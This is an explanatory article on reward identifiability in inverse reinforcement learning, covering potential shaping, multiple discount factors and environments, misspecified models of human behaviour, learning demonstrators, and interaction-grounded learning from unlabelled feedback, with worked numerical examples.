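Reward B produces the same policy because it compensates the actor in state 2, where staying yields 0.78 and leaving yields 8.39. An actor with $\gamma=0$ would ignore that later reward. In state 1, it would favour switching at odds of 4 to 1 under reward A, but staying at about 2,000 to 1 under reward B.

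### Potential shaping

Rewards A and B differ by potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. It takes a function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and changes the reward for a step from $x$ to $x'$ as follows:

$$R'(x,a,x')=R(x,a,x')+\gamma\,\Phi(x')-\Phi(x).$$

The actor gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving. Over a whole trajectory, these gains and losses cancel except for $-\Phi(x_0)$, where $\Phi(x_0)$ is the potential of the starting state. The actor can't change the starting state, so adding the potential gives no policy an advantage over another. Reward B is reward A with a potential of −10 in state 2.

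The two rewards for the toy hospital record also differ in this way, because a potential of 3.58 on normal pressure in the second hour turns the reward that values normal pressure into the one that fixes the reward for waiting at zero.

Ng and his co-authors proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transitions are, provided that $\gamma$ stays the same. This holds only if the shaping term depends on the state the actor actually reaches. A table of $R(x,a)$ stores only the average over next states, which is wrong once the transitions change. Suppose the switch in our example starts to fail half the time. In state 1, an actor with reward A's table still tries to switch 80% of the time, but an actor with reward B's table does so 64% of the time.

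### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what we want to know. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function that turns a reward into data, and an application as a function that turns a reward into an answer. Ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same answer. For example, rewards A and B give the same answer about what the actor will do tomorrow in the same two states, but opposite answers about what an actor with $\gamma=0$ would do.

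For each data source, Skalse and colleagues prove which changes to the reward would go unnoticed even with unlimited data.

| Data | Changes that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| The policy of an optimal actor who uses every equally good action | Any change that keeps the same best actions in each state |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy actor | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible next states while keeping the average |
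| Noisy comparisons of pieces of trajectories | Changes to the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of pieces of trajectories | At least multiplication by a positive number, and in some environments any change that keeps the order and the zero point |

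The Bayesian method uses the softmax rule with ordinary $Q$ values, which is called "Boltzmann-rational". This rule leaves the same ambiguity as maximum causal entropy. Reward can be moved between next states only if it can depend on the outcome. For example, a dose that works half the time could earn 2 when it works and 0 when it doesn't, or 1 either way, and the average reward would be 1 in both cases.

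An optimal actor's behaviour is less informative because it doesn't show how close the alternatives were in reward. A doctor who always chooses fluid over a vasopressor might prefer it by 0.01 or by 100.

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones for the same reason. If a rater prefers one outcome to another 51% of the time, the two are close in value, while 99% suggests a large gap. An error-free ranking of recovery above stability above decline doesn't show whether an even chance of recovery or decline is better than certain stability. Noisy comparisons of single steps would also distinguish reward A from reward B. In state 1, a rater who shared the actor's reward would prefer switching to staying at odds of 4 to 1 under A, and staying to switching at odds of 2,000 to 1 under B. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise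 and on seeing each pair many times.

In an unchanged environment, the ambiguity left by softmax behaviour is harmless for most purposes, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank policies the same way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for an optimal actor, the rewards that fit agree on the best policy but can disagree about how the others rank, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. An audit that scores how far clinicians fell short of the best treatment therefore gets some of its information from their inconsistency.

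The guarantee no longer holds if the discount factor or the transitions change, even slightly. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward can then be the maximum distance from the true one, under a measure that ignores harmless differences. Their proof for transitions uses rewards that depend on the next state.

The two-state example shows how a tiny change in the discount factor can matter so much. Let $d$ be the amount by which $v$ in state 2 exceeds $v$ in state 1, so that $d$ is 0 for reward A and 10 for reward B. For an actor with the same reward and a discount factor of $\gamma_2$, the log-odds of heading for state 2 are

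$$1.39+(\gamma_2-0.9)\,d.$$

At $\gamma_2=0.899$, the multiplier on $d$ is only −0.001, but the original record puts no limit on $d$. With $d=10{,}000$, the odds that this actor avoids state 2 would be more than 5,000 to 1. If the analyst has grounds to rule out such extreme rewards, a small change in the setting can do only limited harm. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves a guarantee of this kind for bounded rewards and small changes in the transitions.

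### A second discount factor

We can also use the same formula to find $d$. An actor with $\gamma_2=0.8$ would head for state 2 in 80% of cases under reward A and 60% under reward B, so we can tell which reward is right by observing that actor. Cao and colleagues prove in general that two suitable actors with the same reward and different discount factors determine the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour.

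*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition when both actors are in the same environment. Each action has a matrix of transition probabilities. If we subtract each of the other matrices from the first and stack the differences, the result must have rank $n-1$, meaning $n-1$ independent rows. In our example, subtracting the matrix for switching from the one for staying gives the rows $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. These have rank 1, so the condition holds. It would fail if the choice of action did not affect where the actor went next.

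Even when the condition holds, the estimate of $d$ can be imprecise. A thousand choices give a standard error of about 0.08 on log-odds near 1.39. We divide by the gap between the discount factors to get $d$, so the error grows as the gap shrinks. If we treat the original policy as exact, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.09 for an actor with $\gamma_2=0$, 0.8 for one with $\gamma_2=0.8$, and 8 for one with $\gamma_2=0.89$. With an error of 8, we could barely tell reward A from reward B.

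The analyst also has to know both discount factors. Suppose reward B is correct and $\gamma_2$ is 0.8, but the analyst believes it is 0.7. The estimate of $d$ is then 5 instead of 10, and the analyst sees no sign of the error because the resulting reward fits both actors perfectly. A third actor with a known discount factor would expose the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) infers the discount factors along with the reward. In its experiments, once there were enough experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed a reward that fitted every expert.

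Actors with the same reward and different, known discount factors may be hard to find. Watching one actor near a deadline may work instead, because an actor with one step left has no later steps to plan for. At the last step, the odds are 4 to 1 that an actor in state 1 switches under reward A, and 2,000 to 1 that it stays under reward B. Cao and colleagues prove that watching one actor approach a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward doesn't change over time and the analyst knows what the final state is worth. In our example, two steps are enough. In a hospital, the value of the final state would be hard to know, because doctors still care what happens to patients after a transfer.

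### Actors in different environments

Actors with the same discount factor can also determine the reward if their actions have different consequences. Each actor's policy gives an expression for the shared reward, with that actor's own unknown $v$. Setting the two expressions equal gives $nK$ equations in $2n$ unknowns. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward follows up to a constant if and only if

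$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_K} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_K}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1,$$

where $T^i_a$ is the transition matrix for action $a$ in actor $i$'s environment and $I$ is the identity matrix. The rank can't reach $2n$, because a constant added to the reward always goes unnoticed. All 100 of their randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions met the condition. They also recovered the reward up to a constant on a grid of 100 squares, using one actor whose moves were replaced by a random step 20% of the time and another for whom this happened 40% of the time.

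As with discount factors, a condition that holds on paper may not be enough in practice. If a second actor's switch fails half the time, the rank condition holds in our example, but that actor's probability of choosing to switch in state 1 is 80% under one reward and 64% under the other, so rewards A and B are hard to tell apart. If the switch never works, the actor's choice depends only on the immediate reward, and the predicted odds are 4 to 1 for switching under one reward and 2,000 to 1 against under the other.

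Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the rank condition holds but behaviour barely distinguishes the true reward from its opposite. The true reward favours one of two states. Actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and almost none in the other, so both actors choose more or less at random. The opposite reward explains this behaviour nearly as well as the true one, but it performs badly in an environment where actions matter. The two researchers replace the pass-or-fail test with the angle between the sets of shaping changes that behaviour in each environment cannot reveal. If the environments differ enough by this measure, a reward that nearly fits both actors is guaranteed to work nearly as well as the true one under any transitions.

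When the transitions are estimated, the matrix must also pass the rank test by a large enough margin to allow for estimation error. Rolland and colleagues measure this margin by the matrix's second-smallest singular value. With four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, this value has to be more than about 2.5 times the error in the transition matrices.

Some parts of a reward remain hidden however many actors we observe. In one of Rolland and colleagues' simulations, a randomly changing wind pushes the actor around a grid. A bonus for wind from the north would never affect the actor's choices, because no action affects the wind. Records from four actors under different wind patterns were still enough to train an optimal policy for any other wind pattern. In general, an inferred reward will work in a new environment if observing an actor there wouldn't rule out any more rewards. Most real records contain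 something the actor can't affect, such as the season or the time of day, so finding a reward that works in new environments is often a more realistic goal than finding the whole reward.

These results assume that every actor follows the behavioural model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the analyst declare how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. Each declaration rules out some rewards, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of candidates. One of the paper's guarantees needs no near-optimal demonstrator, as long as the demonstrations cover enough of the states and actions. However, if a demonstrator is worse than declared, the method may rule out the true reward.

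### Environments the observer chooses

An observer who can design the environments needs surprisingly few of them to infer the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an optimal actor whose reward depends only on the state, and separates two kinds of ambiguity. No experiment can determine the reward's scale and zero point, and none needs to, because they are only a choice of units. The remaining ambiguity comes from observing the actor in too few environments.

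Their procedure first pairs up the states. In each pair, the actor can stay in one state or move to the other, which reveals its preference. One environment can test all the pairs at once, and the preferred states are paired again in the next round, so finding the best of 64 states takes six rounds. Finding the worst takes six more. The observer then offers, in each remaining state, a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. If the actor takes the gamble, the next round lowers the chance of reaching the best state. Otherwise, the next round raises it. Seven of these rounds locate every state's reward to within 1% of the range between worst and best, for a total of 19 environments. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision.

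Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also study an observer who must choose from a fixed list of environments. A simple rule is to pick the environment that is sure to eliminate the most candidate rewards. This rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy. They tested the approach on 100-square mazes whose walls the observer could move. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of the standard estimates was off by more than 5 on some square.

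*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) studies a teacher who knows the reward and wants a learner to infer it from limited feedback. In one example, a reward learned in the first of two environments works in both, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first. What a learner can infer from an environment depends on which features can vary across its trajectories, so the teacher has to choose the environments before choosing the feedback within them.

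### Narrower classes of reward

Often the analyst observes only one actor in one environment and has to narrow the possibilities by assumption. In the two-state example, one could assume that the reward depends only on the state (reward C), or set the reward for staying to zero in both states (reward D). Rewards A, B, C and D all reproduce the actor's policy exactly.

| Reward | Stay in 1 | Switch from 1 | Stay in 2 | Switch from 2 | Choice in state 1 at $\gamma=0$ |
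|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $v=0$ | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 | Switch, 4 to 1 |
| B: $v=10$ in state 2 | −1.61 | −9.22 | 0.78 | 8.39 | Stay, 2,000 to 1 |
| C: depends only on the state | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.07 | −0.07 | Even odds |
| D: staying earns zero | 0 | 13.86 | 0 | −13.86 | Switch, 1,000,000 to 1 |

Reward C assumes that the reward depends only on the state, and the actor's choices can partly test this. If switching and staying earn the same in state 1, only the difference in future value can explain why the actor prefers to switch, so $0.9d$ must equal 1.39 and $d$ must be 1.54. The choices in state 2 give the same value of $d$. If the actor had stayed in state 2 only 60% of the time, those choices would have given $d = 0.45$, and no state-only reward would have fitted. Cao and colleagues turn this check into a general condition. When a state-only reward exists, it is unique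 up to a constant under the same rank condition that applies to two discount factors. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a related rank condition for AIRL, under which a recovered state-only reward carries over to any other transitions.

Reward D follows the economists' convention of fixing one action's reward, here by setting the reward for staying to zero. Kang credits the identification result for this convention to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). No record of choices can contradict the assumption, because every policy has some reward function that fits it and gives staying zero reward. The assumption needs outside support, such as evidence that staying has no immediate benefit or harm.

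Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features can make it possible to infer the reward from otherwise insufficient data, if the features are right. Rolland and colleagues simulated firms that decide how much to invest while their productivity fluctuates randomly. With 400 states, determining the reward required the matrix to have rank 799, but data from two firms gave a rank of only 552. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the same data gave the correct weights of 1, 1 and −1. They had built the simulation from these three features, but an analyst studying a real firm would have to guess them.

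If the reward can change over time, behaviour leaves one free number for every state at every step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) choose the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm starts at the end of the record and works backwards, keeping the same reward for as long as it can explain the behaviour and starting a new one when it can't. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes, and the algorithm needs only a reasonable amount of computation. An actor whose goals change often would violate the assumption that the reward rarely changes.

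*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to choose one of the rewards that fit the behaviour, and proves how quickly estimates from a finite record approach that reward. A longer record makes the estimate more precise, but the actor's own reward may be a different one that also fits.

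## When the assumed model of the actor is wrong

Suppose an app lists two options, and the second is worth 1 more to the user than the first. Half the time, the user takes the first option out of habit. The rest of the time, the user follows the softmax rule at $\lambda=1$. The user then takes the first option 63% of the time ($0.5+0.5\times0.269=0.634$). The standard inversion estimates that the first option is worth $\log(0.634/0.366)=0.55$ more than the second, which has the wrong sign. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the sign.

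Assuming the wrong list of options can have the same effect. If a hospital runs out of vasopressors on 60% of days, doctors who favour them over fluid by 9 to 1 will give them only 36% of the time. An analyst who doesn't know about the shortage will infer a preference for fluid of 0.58. In the most extreme case that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes, a person's choice is the worst, by their true reward, of the options a robot thinks they had, so the robot infers nearly the opposite reward.

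In the habit example, swapping the order of the options would reveal a problem, because the user would then take the preferred option 87% of the time, up from 37%. An analyst who assumes a habit would take the difference of 50 percentage points as the habit's strength and correctly infer from the remaining choices that the preferred option is worth 1 more than the other. An analyst who instead assumes that the user likes the top position because it saves effort would infer that the position is worth 1.21 and that the preferred option is worth only 0.66 more than the other. Both accounts fit both frequencies exactly.

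### Reward or irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't settle such disagreements. They describe an actor as a reward plus a planner, a rule that turns the reward into a policy and includes all the actor's biases. For any policy and any reward, at least one planner produces that policy from that reward, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Observing the actor in more environments often reduces the ambiguity that remains under a correct behavioural model, but it need not reduce this ambiguity, because the planner can also differ between environments.

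The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They find three absurd explanations that are about as short as possible:

- The actor wants nothing and follows the policy anyway.
- The actor gets a reward for doing whatever it does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
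- The actor gets a penalty for doing whatever it does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits the policy must contain enough information to compute it, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. These three explanations add only a few lines to it. A realistic account would need many more details, such as the size of each of the actor's biases. For example, people who have just thought about an irrelevant number offer prices closer to that number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

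Preferring simpler explanations also can't determine the sign of the reward. If we flip the sign of a realistic reward and have the planner flip it back, the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. It is then about as simple to explain a patient's behaviour by saying that they want to recover and act sensibly as by saying that they want to get worse and fail every time.

The sign argument is the stronger of the two, since it requires only a programming language that can express negation easily. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer than the absurd ones, and they support this with examples. Program length also depends on the language. One could design a language that makes the right answer short, but one would need to know the right answer first.

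Neither argument rules out inferring a reward from behaviour if further assumptions are made. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake and can't come from observation alone. Even the weak assumption that people don't consistently defeat their own aims would exclude the reversed reward. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, which the two researchers take as a sign that people share such assumptions.

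Psychology can supply more specific assumptions. Skalse and Abate point to methods that model people's tendency to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and others that allow for attitudes to risk. Tasks with a known reward can also help measure a bias. For example, if the app offers two identical items, a user with the habit above will choose the first one 75% of the time. This calibration is useful only if the habit is equally strong when the items differ. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations on several tasks. They concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases, according to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022).

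Another source of evidence is how the actor reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as if his were even stronger. Alice calls the bet, which fits two explanations. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be relying on his confidence. If we could see that her decision procedure computes the odds from the cards and calls when they are favourable, the first explanation would be much more plausible. We would still have to be sure that the quantity labelled "odds" in the procedure represents the odds.

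### Which errors a model tolerates

No behavioural model of people will be exactly right, so we need to know which errors leave the inferred reward usable. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data. Their weaker standard of success requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stricter standard requires it to rank all policies the same way.

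| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal actor | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational actor | Any, if the best actions in each state are still the most frequent | A wrong temperature |
| Maximum-causal-entropy actor | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong temperature |

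Of the three models, Boltzmann rationality tolerates the most error in the assumed model of the actor, and maximum causal entropy is second. Under maximum causal entropy, the most frequent action may not be the best, because an action gains value from the number of good options that follow it. Suppose one turn leads to two equally good routes and another leads to a single route, and an actor takes the first turn 52% of the time because its routes are slightly better. At $\lambda=1$, an analyst who assumes maximum causal entropy will infer that each of those two routes has a reward 0.61 lower than the single route.

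These guarantees are demanding because they have to hold for every possible reward. When the user prefers the second option by 1, the habit of taking the first reverses the inferred preference only if it determines more than 32% of choices. But any such habit, however rare, reverses the inferred preference when the true preference is small enough, so even the Boltzmann model doesn't count as robust to it.

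None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the resulting error on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If actions affect the next state, any mistake in the discount factor, however small, can produce an error of about 0.5. The error again comes from potential shaping of unlimited size.

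Small departures from the assumed policy can be even more damaging. For the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models, Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce an error close to 1 in the inferred reward. For example, if one of two options has a reward 0.01 higher than the other, a Boltzmann actor chooses it 50.25% of the time at $\lambda=1$. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.75%, the inferred preference reverses.

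This is compatible with the Boltzmann model's tolerance in the earlier paper, because that tolerance depends on which action is most frequent, not on how closely the behaviour matches the model. A wrong temperature can change the best option's share from 52% to 99% without affecting the ranking, while a shift of half a percentage point can reverse the ranking if the options are nearly equal. Errors are also measured differently in the two papers. Two rewards with the same best policies pass the weaker test in the 2023 paper, but they can be far apart on the 2024 scale if they rank the other policies differently.

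Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They construct a case in which the true behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but the inferred reward is very wrong, though this requires distorting the actor's behaviour at exactly the actions in the record. They also prove that if the log-probability of each action is a sufficiently curved, concave function of the reward's parameters, the expected squared error in those parameters is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model. In their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

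The main difference is again how the researchers measure error. In the example with two nearly equal options, mistaking a preference of 0.01 for −0.01 gives a squared error of 0.0004, which Hong and colleagues would consider tiny. It is the maximum error on Skalse and Abate's scale, because that scale ignores the size of rewards. If we only want to make that one choice for the actor, the mistake reduces the reward by 0.01. The sign matters more if we plan to train a system to pursue the inferred reward as far as it can.

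Hong and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the data determine a unique reward, but behaviour is usually consistent with more than one. The habit in the opening example also violates the concavity condition, because as the first option gets worse, the log-probability of choosing it falls and then levels off at $\log 0.5$, which a concave function can't do.

### When irrationality helps

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how biases affect reward inference, using simulated actors whose true rewards they knew. They generated 20 random decision processes, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 possible reward functions. The simulated actors had biases such as optimism, short-sightedness or an illusion of control, at various strengths. The researchers then ran exact Bayesian inference on records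 of 3, 15 or 30 steps and measured how much probability it gave to the true reward.

With 30 steps and a correct model of the actor, every type of bias except one based on loss aversion made inference more accurate than perfect rationality did when the bias was at its most helpful strength. Optimism helped the most. A biased actor may behave differently under rewards that would all lead a perfectly rational actor to do the same thing. Noise can help for the same reason.

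In a driving simulation, a driver wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the researchers tested four rewards that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead did much the same thing under all four. One who planned only three steps ahead merged between the cars under some rewards, but went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough. The researchers scored each inference by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Giving all four rewards equal probability scores 1.39. The score was 1.38 for the far-sighted driver and 0.69 for the short-sighted one, about the same as narrowing four possibilities to two.

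When the researchers wrongly assumed that the biased actors were Boltzmann-rational, inference was sometimes worse than keeping the initial probabilities. The loss from using the wrong model was much greater than the differences between the biases under correct models. In one grid world, a short-sighted actor headed for a nearby reward because it couldn't see a better one further away. In the Boltzmann model the actor can see both rewards, so the inference from its choice was that the distant one wasn't much better.

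The analyst's model doesn't have to be perfect. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength still gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even a model with the wrong form of short-sightedness did better. The simulations don't show whether real people's biases are of a helpful type and strength, and people usually have several at once.

### Actors who are still learning

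An actor who is still learning tries some actions partly to find out how good they are. Suppose an actor alternates between two options for 1,000 rounds, concludes that one is worse, and takes the other for the next 9,000 rounds. An analyst who assumes a fixed softmax policy will infer a preference that depends on how many rounds are included: zero from the first 1,000, 1.10 from the first 2,000, and 2.94 from all 10,000.

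Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that such a record can reveal the true gap if we know how the actor learns. One of the learning rules they study tries all the remaining options in turn and drops an option once its average reward is clearly below the best. A large gap is obvious early, so the time at which an option is dropped reveals the size of the gap. With rewards between 0 and 1, and $T$ rounds in all, an option dropped after $n$ tries is worse than the best by about

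$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}.$$

For $T=10{,}000$, an option dropped after 500 tries is about 0.38 worse, and one dropped after 2,000 tries is about 0.19 worse. The observer sees no rewards, but their error shrinks almost as fast as if they saw them all. The observer learns more from an actor who makes more mistakes while learning, because the estimate of an option's reward becomes more accurate the more often the actor tries it.

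Some learning rules are less informative. An actor might explore at random for a fixed number of rounds, then commit to whichever option did best. The timing of the switch doesn't depend on how far the other options fall short, so the observer can learn only which option won. The observer therefore has to know which rule the actor follows. An observer who knows the rule but not how cautious the actor is can still tell that one option falls short by twice as much as another. Guo and colleagues leave actors who choose randomly, as people often do, for future work.

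The inverse contextual bandits method of Hüyük and colleagues applies to actors whose context changes. In one version, the actor holds a probability distribution over how much each feature matters, draws a set of weights from it, chooses by the softmax rule and updates the distribution after seeing the outcome. The analyst sees only the contexts and choices. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true reward and the actor's initial beliefs, then repeatedly samples outcomes and beliefs that could have produced the recorded choices and adjusts the guess to make those samples more probable. A more flexible version assumes only that beliefs change smoothly.

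The researchers tested both versions on simulated actors who allocated livers to real patients. This table gives the average error in the inferred beliefs for three of the actors.

| Method | Actor who updates beliefs step by step | Actor who learns everything at once | Actor who learns, then partly forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every feature | 0.395 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| One fixed reward | 0.206 | 0.262 | 0.154 |
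| Separate rewards for ten periods | 0.407 | 0.398 | 0.388 |
| Step-by-step updating | 0.140 | 0.234 | 0.147 |
| Smoothly changing beliefs | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.140 |

Fitting a separate reward to each of ten periods did worse than giving every feature equal weight, probably because each period had too little data. Assuming that later choices are better than earlier ones also failed badly, since patients who arrive later may be sicker. *IBCB* (2024) simplifies the problem for actors who update their policy in batches and solves it with quadratic programming. On one measure of fit to test data, it scored 0.84 and a method with a fixed reward scored 0.82, a difference within the spread of the results.

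Hüyük and colleagues also applied the flexible version to American liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. Two blood measurements, creatinine and a clotting measure called INR, had little influence in 2000 but gained importance in the following years. A severity score that relies heavily on both came into use in 2002. The two measurements then became less important as more patients received exceptions to the score, and more important again after exceptions were capped in 2015. The algorithm was not given any information about these events, so the match is good evidence that it detects real changes in practice. It is weaker evidence about clinicians' beliefs, because clinicians just following new rules would have produced the same pattern.

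### Signs of a wrong model

Several patterns in a record suggest that the behavioural model is wrong:

- The fitted reward changes with the order of the options. In the opening example, the preference changes from −0.55 to 1.86 when the preferred option moves to the top. Randomising the order makes this visible.
- The fitted reward changes over time or with the length of the record. The actor may be learning, or the rules, available options or goals may have changed.
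- Removing one option changes the ratio between the others, which the softmax rule for a single choice doesn't allow. The actor may treat similar options as one, or may not have considered every option on the list.
- An option's share stays well below 100% however good it becomes. In the habit example, the second option can never get more than 50%.
- The model predicts held-out choices worse than behaviour cloning does. If the features are adequate, the rule that connects reward to choice is a likely cause.

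A wrong model can also pass all these tests. With one actor in one environment, a separate reward for each state and action can fit the behaviour perfectly at any assumed discount factor. A reversed reward with a reversed planner makes the same predictions as the original reward and planner in every environment. Detecting these errors requires outside evidence, such as the actor's choices in a task where we know the reward.

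## Learning a reward from unlabelled feedback

Interaction-grounded learning needs no behavioural model because the system itself chose the recorded actions. The system observes the context, its action and the feedback, but never the latent reward $r$, which is 0 or 1 in the simplest version.

Xie and colleagues give the example of a smart speaker that learns from a household's own ways of showing pleasure or annoyance. Nobody tells the speaker that "cheers" means a good answer. It has to use the same record to learn both a policy that gives good answers and a reward decoder, a function that estimates the reward from feedback.

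### Why some assumption is necessary

Suppose the speaker's only feedback is a log entry that repeats the request and the answer. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, use a case like this to prove that no algorithm can succeed without further assumptions. If the reward depends only on the request and the answer, someone with the right formula could calculate it from the log entry, but the entry gives the speaker no new information. A household that likes short answers and one that likes long answers would produce identical records, so an algorithm that learns the right policy for one would learn the wrong policy for the other.

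Xie and colleagues (2021) assume that feedback depends only on the reward, which we can write as $y\perp (x,a)\mid r$. Once we know whether an answer was good, also knowing the request and the answer doesn't help us predict how the household will react.

### The contrast with a bad policy

The decoder $\psi(y)$ gives each piece of feedback a score between 0 and 1, the decoded reward. Xie and colleagues compare each policy's average decoded reward with that of a policy they know to be bad, such as choosing at random. Without this comparison, a decoder that outputs 1 for everything would give any policy a perfect score.

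Let $\psi_1$ be the decoder's average output when $r=1$, and $\psi_0$ its average output when $r=0$. Because feedback depends only on the reward, these two averages are the same for every policy. A policy that earns a reward in a fraction $V(\pi)$ of rounds then has an average decoded reward of

$$V(\pi,\psi)=V(\pi)\,\psi_1+(1-V(\pi))\,\psi_0.$$

Subtracting the same expression for the bad policy gives

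$$V(\pi,\psi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi)=\big(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)(\psi_1-\psi_0).$$

The system can estimate the left side from its record. The right side is the policy's true lead over the bad policy, multiplied by the decoder's quality, $\psi_1-\psi_0$. A decoder that always outputs 1 has a quality of zero, so it no longer gets a good score.

Suppose the household says "cheers" after 70% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and the decoder outputs 1 for "cheers" and 0 for anything else. The decoder's quality is 0.5. The average decoded reward is 0.50 for a policy that gives good answers 60% of the time, and 0.25 for a random policy that gives them 10% of the time. The decoded lead is therefore 0.25, half the true lead of 0.5. The decoder makes many mistakes, but they shrink every policy's lead by the same factor, so the policies stay in the right order.

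A record of random actions is enough to score any policy. The system keeps the rounds in which the random action matched the policy's choice and counts each one $K$ times. With $K = 10$ actions, a record of 60,000 rounds has about 6,000 matches.

### The mirror-image solution

The product on the right side is also positive when both factors are negative. A policy that always fails, paired with a decoder that treats failure as success, therefore gets a positive score too. With ten actions, one of them right, random choices succeed 10% of the time. A perfect policy and decoder score $(1-0.1)\times 1=0.9$. The reversed pair scores $(0-0.1)\times(-1)=0.1$, so picking the higher score gives the right answer. That isn't always so:

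| Actions | Random success rate | Score of the correct solution | Score of the reversed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, one of them right | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Two, one of them right | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten, eight of them right | 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With two actions, the scores are equal and nothing in the record favours either solution. If eight of ten videos would please a user, the method would learn to show the other two. The method therefore works only if random actions fail most of the time.

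The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed rewards, and the remedy there is an assumption about people's aims. The remedy here is an assumption about how rare success is, which is often easier to justify. For example, someone who builds a number-guessing system knows that random guesses are usually wrong.

Xie and colleagues' formal condition allows for imperfect policies and decoders. It requires the best achievable score to exceed the random policy's success rate by some margin $\eta$. If one of ten actions is right and the policy is perfect, any decoder with a quality comfortably above 1/9 satisfies the condition.

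In a short record, sampling error can still make the reversed solution look better than the correct one. The paper's online algorithm, E2G, therefore begins with a warm-up of random actions, whose length is proportional to $K^2/\eta^2$. Halving the margin $\eta$ makes the warm-up four times as long. E2G then alternates single random actions with longer and longer runs of the best policy found so far. Its regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, so the average regret per round roughly halves when the number of rounds grows eightfold.

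### The digit experiment

Xie and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The system receives an image and guesses which digit it shows. It then receives another image as feedback, a handwritten 1 after a correct guess and a handwritten 0 after a wrong one, but no information about which one means success. The researchers collected 60,000 random guesses, trained simple linear models on them and repeated the experiment 16 times.

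| What the system learns from | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between trials |
|---|---|---|
| The correct digit for every image | 90.6% | 1.0 |
| Whether its own guess was right | 85.6% | 4.5 |
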